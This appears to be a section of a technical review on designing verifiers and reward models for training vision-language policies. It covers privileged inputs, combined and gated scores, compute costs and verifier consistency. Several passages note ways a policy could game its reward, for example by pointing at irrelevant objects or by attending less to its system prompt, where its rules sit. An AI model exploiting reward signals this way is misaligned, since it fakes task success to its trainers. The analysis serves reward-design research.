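A designer can also give the verifier information that the policy never receives. Fact-RLHF, an early example for vision-language models, added information such as image captions to improve the reward signal, according to *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With a caption, the reward model can check the response against a description of the image as well as the image itself. Salama and Kępa (2026), in *LLM Fine-Tuning Using a Multimodal Reward Model Trained with Ground Truth*, propose a more direct version, in which the reward model learns from the prompt, the response and the correct answer together. In Yao and colleagues' training runs, a reference answer reduced reward hacking, which suggests that this kind of input can help.

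The same information can be harmful if the policy gets it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, captions that gave away the answer cut the policy's gain from training by nearly two thirds. This is a reason to give the two models different inputs, even if the verifier also reads all the policy's instructions.

Argos, the verifier from Tan and colleagues, gets its extra evidence from tools. Its grounding score is the share of the policy's points that fall on the objects they name. In a small training run with about 1,500 examples, Tan and colleagues compared the full reward with one for correct answers only. The full reward scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher on seven of eight benchmarks and 0.6 points lower on the eighth. These differences are small, and a policy could exploit the grounding score, since pointing correctly at an irrelevant object earns full marks.

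ViCARD, which Huang and Chen (2026), in *ViCARD*, describe, uses a closer look at the image as the privileged input. A teacher model sees a crop of the relevant region, and the student sees only the whole image. The teacher starts as a copy of the student and then follows it slowly through training, so its advantage comes mainly from the crop. For each word $y_t$ that the student wrote, the method computes

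$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{crop}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{whole image})$$

with the same teacher model reading both. In one wrong response, the crop lowered the probability of the word "three" from 0.136 to about 0.0004, which makes $\Delta_t$ about −5.8. Training then puts more of the penalty for the wrong answer on that word and less on the words around it. The answer key still decides whether the response as a whole gets a reward or a penalty.

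If all the student's answers to a question are wrong, GRPO has nothing to compare. Huang and Chen found this happened on 22% of 1,595 training questions for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. In these cases, ViCARD has the teacher answer from the crop. If the teacher's answer is correct, the student learns from the teacher's word probabilities on the student's own failed attempts.

On six sets of questions about fine visual detail, ViCARD scored 75.2% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.0% for GRPO. With the 9-billion-parameter model, ViCARD scored 75.4% and GRPO 72.5%. Without the fallback for questions the student always got wrong, ViCARD scored 74.0% with the smaller model and 72.8% with the larger one. So most of the smaller model's gain came from the other part of the method, but nearly all of the larger model's gain depended on the fallback.

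The crop also has a drawback. Huang and Chen trained students with an earlier method that copies a teacher that reads the crop, without checking answers. One of these students counted three people in the foreground of a picture and missed two others. Another gave a chart's grand total, $228 million, when the question asked for the total of only two assets, $156 million. These are selected cases, but they illustrate that a better view of part of the image can't replace attention to what the user asked.

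Captions, answer keys, tools and crops give the verifier more information about the task, but not the instructions the policy received. Their success is therefore an argument against matching the verifier's inputs to the policy's for its own sake, and only weak support for showing the verifier the policy's instructions.

### One score for grounding and one for compliance

A designer who wants to protect against bad guidance and also enforce rules could use two verifiers. One would read the source input and give a grounding score $G$. The other would also read the policy's instructions and give a compliance score $C$.

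The hatched bar example shows how to divide the work between the two verifiers. "The ace bar is hatched and ends at 9" is an observation, so the first verifier can check it against the image. "The total is 3" depends on the forecast rule, so the second verifier has to judge it. If the first verifier also scored the total, it would reject it, as before.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them, with weight $w$ on $C$ and $1-w$ on $G$. This is the earlier formula for a biased verifier, improved because the designer now chooses $w$ and can measure and adjust it. But if $C$ includes compliance with guidance, and the guidance is to use 6 for a bar that ends at 9, there is again a trade-off between following the guidance and reading the bar correctly. Limiting $C$ to rules and criteria would avoid most such conflicts, because rules and criteria rarely contain claims about a particular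 picture.

Many rewards simply add separate scores together. The reward in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) adds scores for a correct answer, attention to the image and the required format. The attention score is the ratio of the policy's attention on the image to its attention on the system prompt. A policy could raise this score by attending less to the system prompt, which contains its rules, and the format score would penalize only violations of the rules about format.

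GRPO makes the problem worse because it adds the scores before it normalizes them. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that different combinations of scores with the same sum then get the same advantage. With equal weights, a grounded step that disobeys the guidance can't be distinguished from an ungrounded step that obeys it. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also warns that when two scores move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies within the group, so dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. Wrong guidance makes the scores move in opposite directions because the steps that obey it score lower on grounding.

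*GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each score within the group, then adds the results and rescales the sums across the training batch. Suppose half the solutions write 6, half write 9, and $w$ is 0.51. GRPO gives the obedient solutions an advantage of +1. Under GDPO their two normalized scores nearly cancel, leaving 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02 before the final rescaling, which should change it little if the scores agree in most other groups. GDPO also helps when one solution obeys and three others are wrong in different ways. With $w$ at 0.1, the obedient one gets about +0.17 instead of +1.73. The sign is still wrong in both cases, so GDPO limits the damage from a badly chosen weight without removing the conflict. It also doesn't prevent $G$ and $C$ from partly counting the same success twice when the guidance is right and they rise together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026)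 addresses this kind of overlap between rewards.

A gate removes the conflict by counting one score only if another is high enough. Argos uses one based on the final answer. A wrong answer gets no credit for grounding or reasoning, while a correct one earns

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{reasoning}}}{2.1}$$

A correct answer with no correctly placed points still earns at least 0.48, so good pointing can't make up for a wrong answer. The ablation described above removed scores from this formula, so it doesn't show whether the gate is better than a plain sum. *Look Before You Reason* (2026) uses a related rule that lets the extra scores help a partly correct solution but not lift a correct one above 1.

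Grounding would be the gate for the two scores here, so compliance would count only for steps the image supports. Writing 6 for the ace bar would then receive no reward, regardless of the guidance. The gate can't help if the grounding verifier misreads the bar in the same way.

Gates also hold back useful feedback, an effect Zhang and colleagues measured while training OmniVerifier-M1. They rewarded the verifier for deciding whether an image matched its prompt and, if it didn't, for drawing a box around the error. In the gated version, the box counted only when the decision was right, so a verifier that caught 60% of the bad images would get feedback on its boxes for only that 60%. In the other version, finding the error was a separate task. Training the tasks separately raised accuracy on a test of visual verification from 66.1% to 66.8% for one starting model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for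 another. Both gains are under one point, though Zhang and colleagues call the advantage substantial, and the separate version also trained on extra copies of the bad images.

*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) describes a design that keeps the scores separate. In one variant, a text-only judge receives a list of facts about the image, such as "a segment is labeled 6", and counts how many of them the policy's response reflects. This score updates only the vision encoder, the part of the policy that processes the image, and the final answer gets a separate score. A similar split between compliance and grounding would keep obedience from outweighing grounding in a single sum. But it might not stop a policy from copying bad guidance. If the vision encoder registered the 9 correctly but the language part of the model wrote 6, the grounding score would update the wrong part.

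These designs combine grounding with correct answers, formats or the location of errors. To test the proposal itself, researchers would need to compare a verifier with a shared view, one with a separate view, and a pair of verifiers on the same problems. Some problems would need to include a rule that changes the right answer, and others would need to include guidance that contradicts the image. A single verifier with a separate view should fail on the first group, and one with a shared view is more likely to fail on the second. The pair is worth using only if it does well on both.

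## What separate inputs cost

Separate inputs take away information the verifier could have used and give engineers more to keep consistent. They add little computation, because running a second model takes a lot of compute whether or not the verifier reads the policy's guidance.

### The price of a second model

Sun and colleagues trained the Guided Verifier on 20 Nvidia H20 GPUs. Sixteen generated the policy's solutions and updated its weights, and the other four ran the frozen verifier as a separate service. With at most ten turns per conversation and eight conversations per problem, one problem can require 80 verifier calls. A verifier that also read its old guidance would need the same service and number of calls.

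Guidance also makes the policy wait. In *KnowGPO*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained text-only search agents with a verifier that scores each step but gives no guidance. In each training round, the agents took 2,574 seconds to generate searches and the verifier took 356 seconds to check them. The checking ran alongside the next batch of searches, so it added almost nothing to the total time. Within a conversation, the Guided Verifier can't run alongside the policy in this way, because the policy needs the guidance before it can write the next step.

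*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets a text model keep writing while the check runs. If the check finds a violation, the system discards everything written since the check began and resumes with feedback, up to five times. A solution with no violations takes no extra time. The Guided Verifier also replies to correct steps, and it would have to give up that routine guidance to work this way.

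### Prefix caching

When a language model reads a token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. Prefix caching stores these numbers so that if a later request to the same model begins with exactly the same tokens, the software reuses the stored numbers and processes only the remaining tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes conversations as a natural use for this, because each turn resends everything before it and adds new text at the end.

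The match must run unbroken from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models, identifies each stored block by its own tokens and all the tokens before them, according to its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*. Deleting a sentence from the middle of an input therefore makes the stored keys and values after it unusable, even though the later words are the same. Caching doesn't change what the model writes. According to vLLM's documentation, it saves time only on reading the input, not on writing the reply.

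### Three turns, counted in tokens

The table applies Sun and colleagues' formulas for the two inputs, with assumed lengths of 500 tokens for the image and question, 200 for the policy's system prompt, 500 for the verifier's system prompt, 100 for each of the policy's steps and 50 for each piece of guidance. Li, He and colleagues report in *PrefixFlow* (2026) that prompts for chart and diagram questions typically have 350 to 640 tokens. The figures for the verifier's system prompt, the steps and the guidance are close to the message lengths in CoRe, the verifier's training data. "New" tokens are those that aren't available from the cache.

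| Turn | Policy's input | New | Verifier's input | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 850 | 50 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 3 | 950 | 150 | 1,300 | 100 |

Each new step is added only to the end of the verifier's input, so after the first turn the verifier processes only the latest step. Over three turns, it processes 1,300 tokens instead of 3,600.

The policy's input changes in the middle at the third turn, when it loses $g_1$, the first piece of guidance. The policy wrote its second step, $o_2$, after reading $g_1$, so the stored numbers for $o_2$ depend on text that is no longer there. The policy has to process $o_2$ again, along with the new guidance. In a ten-turn conversation it would reprocess eight steps, or 800 tokens. But this reprocessing comes from dropping the policy's old guidance, and a designer could keep that guidance without showing it to the verifier.

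Showing the verifier its own guidance would save no computation. The guidance's keys and values are already stored from when the verifier wrote it, so a verifier that kept the whole history would still process 1,300 new tokens. Its third input would be 100 tokens longer, which takes slightly more memory. A verifier that read only the latest guidance, as the policy does, would have to process $o_2$ and $g_2$ again at the third turn, raising the total to 1,450 tokens.

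These counts are calculations from assumed lengths. Sun and colleagues' figures of 327 and 391 verifier tokens also favour the separate view, though it is unclear what they include. The effect on training time is probably small. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) found that prefix caching cut the time models spent generating solutions by 0.5% in short conversations with under 100 tokens per turn, and by 26% when separate batches reused an opening of about 1,500 tokens. Conversations about images have a longer opening than Verma's short ones, so caching may help them more. But most of that benefit would come from the image and the system prompt, which stay cached under either view.

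Dropping the policy's old guidance may require more computation when the algorithm updates the policy, because the update uses the probability of each step given what the policy had read when it wrote that step. If the policy kept all its guidance, one pass over a 1,100-token transcript would give the probabilities for all three steps. With old guidance dropped, a simple implementation would process a separate sequence for each turn, of 800, 950 and 1,050 tokens, for a total of 2,800. For ten turns, the total would be 2,150 tokens with all guidance kept and 12,950 with old guidance dropped.

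PrefixFlow reduces this kind of repetition by processing an opening shared by many sequences only once. It made policy updates up to 4.4 times faster when the shared opening was 83% of each sequence. Here it could do this for the system prompt, image and question, but not the steps, which differ between conversations. The verifier is frozen, so its input doesn't affect how long updates take.

### When one model plays both roles

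Two models with different weights can't use each other's keys and values, even if they read the same text. The Guided Verifier and its policy started from the same model, but training changed both. Sharing an input could therefore save computation only if a single set of weights served as both policy and verifier.

*RebaseKV* (Qin, M S and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay when one text model played five roles in turn on math problems, each with its own instructions at the start of the prompt. Most of the text after the instructions was the same, but the different openings made prefix caching fail. The model had to read the whole prompt again, which took 135 milliseconds before the first new word. *RebaseKV* cut this to 46 milliseconds by starting the reply from the previous role's cached values while the model computed the correct ones.

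Using the previous role's numbers for the whole reply cut accuracy from 90.6% to 75.4%, and the role that was supposed to write code did so 3% of the time instead of 100%. A designer therefore can't avoid the rereading by running a verifier on the policy's stored numbers unchanged.

Putting the role's instructions last would keep the opening of the input identical. In a similar approach by Bhat and colleagues, a copy of the reasoning model continues from the partial solution with an extra prompt and extracts the values to check. The copy has read everything the policy read, but the program that checks the values receives only the values themselves.

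The order of the input would also affect how much computation is needed to call the verifier twice per turn, once with its guidance to write advice and once without it to give a score. If both calls began with the same system prompt, image and question, the verifier would process 1,500 new tokens over three turns, compared with 1,300 for one call per turn. If each call began with a different system prompt, it would process 2,600. It would also write two replies per turn, although the second could be just a score.

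### Forgetting the question

The Guided Verifier's prompt tells it to end each message with a question or a small task for the policy, but its input at the next turn doesn't include that question or task. In the problem about the area between two curves, the task was to pick a test point, such as $x = 1$, and compare the two functions there. The policy replied that it would perform the check "as requested", and the verifier ended the conversation. The published transcript omits part of that reply, so the policy may have done the check, but the verifier couldn't compare the reply with a request missing from its input. The answer was right in any case, since the functions equal 3 and 1.5 at $x = 1$.

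A verifier that can't see its earlier guidance could also reject a valid step. Under its prompt, an invented line in a diagram is a hallucination unless the solution explicitly introduces the line as a construction. Suppose the verifier suggests drawing a line from A to E, and the policy starts using the line without introducing it. The guidance introduces the line, but a verifier with separate inputs doesn't see that guidance and could treat the line as invented. None of the published transcripts contains this case, but it follows from the prompt and the input formula.

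Sun and colleagues publish a case in which the verifier rejected a valid solution, but hiding the guidance didn't cause the rejection. The task was to find the angle EOD in a circle with center O, where the diameter CD passes through the midpoint of the chord EF. The policy used an isosceles triangle to show that the angle FOD is 40°, then used symmetry to conclude that EOD is also 40°. The verifier marked the two angles as unequal because they face different arcs, but the same message described those arcs as equal, which makes the angles equal too. The policy then derived 40° again using the verifier's method.

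This happened at the first turn, before any guidance had been given, so forgotten guidance can't explain it. A shared view would have added only the policy's system prompt, and the contradiction was within one message. Sun and colleagues attribute the rejection to rigidity about solution methods and treat the extra turn as an efficiency loss. If such rejections were common enough, they could also cancel the benefit of guidance, as the error theorem showed.

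The circle problem whose answer is 35° is a better example of repetition and contradiction. A late checkpoint of the policy, serving as the verifier, objected twice and then dropped its objections. It objected first to treating one angle as twice another and then to assuming that two arcs were equal, but it gave the same hint about the angles both times. If it had seen its earlier messages, it might have tried a different hint after the first one failed, or at least maintained its objection.

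Training the verifier may matter more than giving it a memory of its earlier guidance. Sun and colleagues report that the untrained verifier often had long, circular exchanges with the policy, while the CoRe-trained one usually finished in two or three turns. Neither had access to its earlier guidance at test time, so lacking that memory doesn't necessarily cause endless repetition.

### How often verifiers reverse themselves

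Chen and colleagues measured a related inconsistency. For each search question, they listed the facts an agent would need to find. After each step, a verifier read the whole search so far, without its own earlier verdicts, and marked which facts the evidence supported. Evidence only accumulates during a search, so a supported fact should normally stay supported.

In tests on 200 searches, five verifiers changed at least one fact from supported back to unsupported in 5.2% to 6.5% of updates. If these reversals were independent, a search with nine updates would have a 38% chance of at least one, even at the lowest rate. More accurate verifiers weren't necessarily much more consistent. The best verifier agreed with human labels 94.7% of the time and the worst 61.4%, but their reversal rates were 5.2% and 6.5%.

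The rates don't measure the harm from hiding earlier verdicts, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a verifier that could see its earlier verdicts. Some reversals may also have corrected earlier mistakes. In the anchoring experiments, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer wrong labels when it could see them, so a verifier with a record of its verdicts might be more consistent partly because it repeats its errors.

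Chen and colleagues keep the memory outside the verifier. A program records each fact the verifier has marked as supported and ignores any later reversal. This keeps the verifier's own verdicts out of its input, but it also makes a false approval permanent. If the verifier had a 2% chance of approving an unsupported fact each time it checked one, and its errors were independent, ten such checks would give an 18% chance of a permanent mistake. A similar record in the Guided Verifier would have kept the incorrect count of six baseballs per bucket even if the verifier had later rejected it.

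### Two inputs to maintain

If the reward model and the policy see different inputs, engineers have to maintain two prompt templates and make sure that changes to one don't conflict with the other. The baseball problem showed what can go wrong when a rule appears only in the policy's prompt.

The verifier's prompt also changes between training and testing. In training, the verifier may end the conversation once the answer has the right format. At test time, it must wait for a message containing only the answer, so a policy that has learned to give its reasoning and answer together may need an extra turn. In one transcript, the policy had already picked the right option when the verifier asked for the answer in the required format. In others, the verifier broke the rule and ended the conversation after a message that also contained reasoning. Separate inputs leave more places for this kind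 of mismatch to occur, though a shared input wouldn't prevent it.

Separate inputs also make logging harder. A transcript of a guided conversation contains every step and every piece of guidance, but neither model receives all of it. Someone explaining a score from the transcript could attribute it to a sentence that the verifier never received. To avoid this, engineers would need to save the exact input for each call, or enough information to rebuild it.

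Developers using separate inputs would also need to confirm that the verifier sees the same view in training and in use. They could run saved conversations through the training and deployment software and compare the verifier's inputs token by token. The comparison should include the examples used to train the verifier, since it may have been trained with its earlier replies visible. Searching the inputs for leaked guidance would also help, but a match might not be a leak, because the policy may have repeated the guidance in its own steps. None of these studies measured how much work these checks take.
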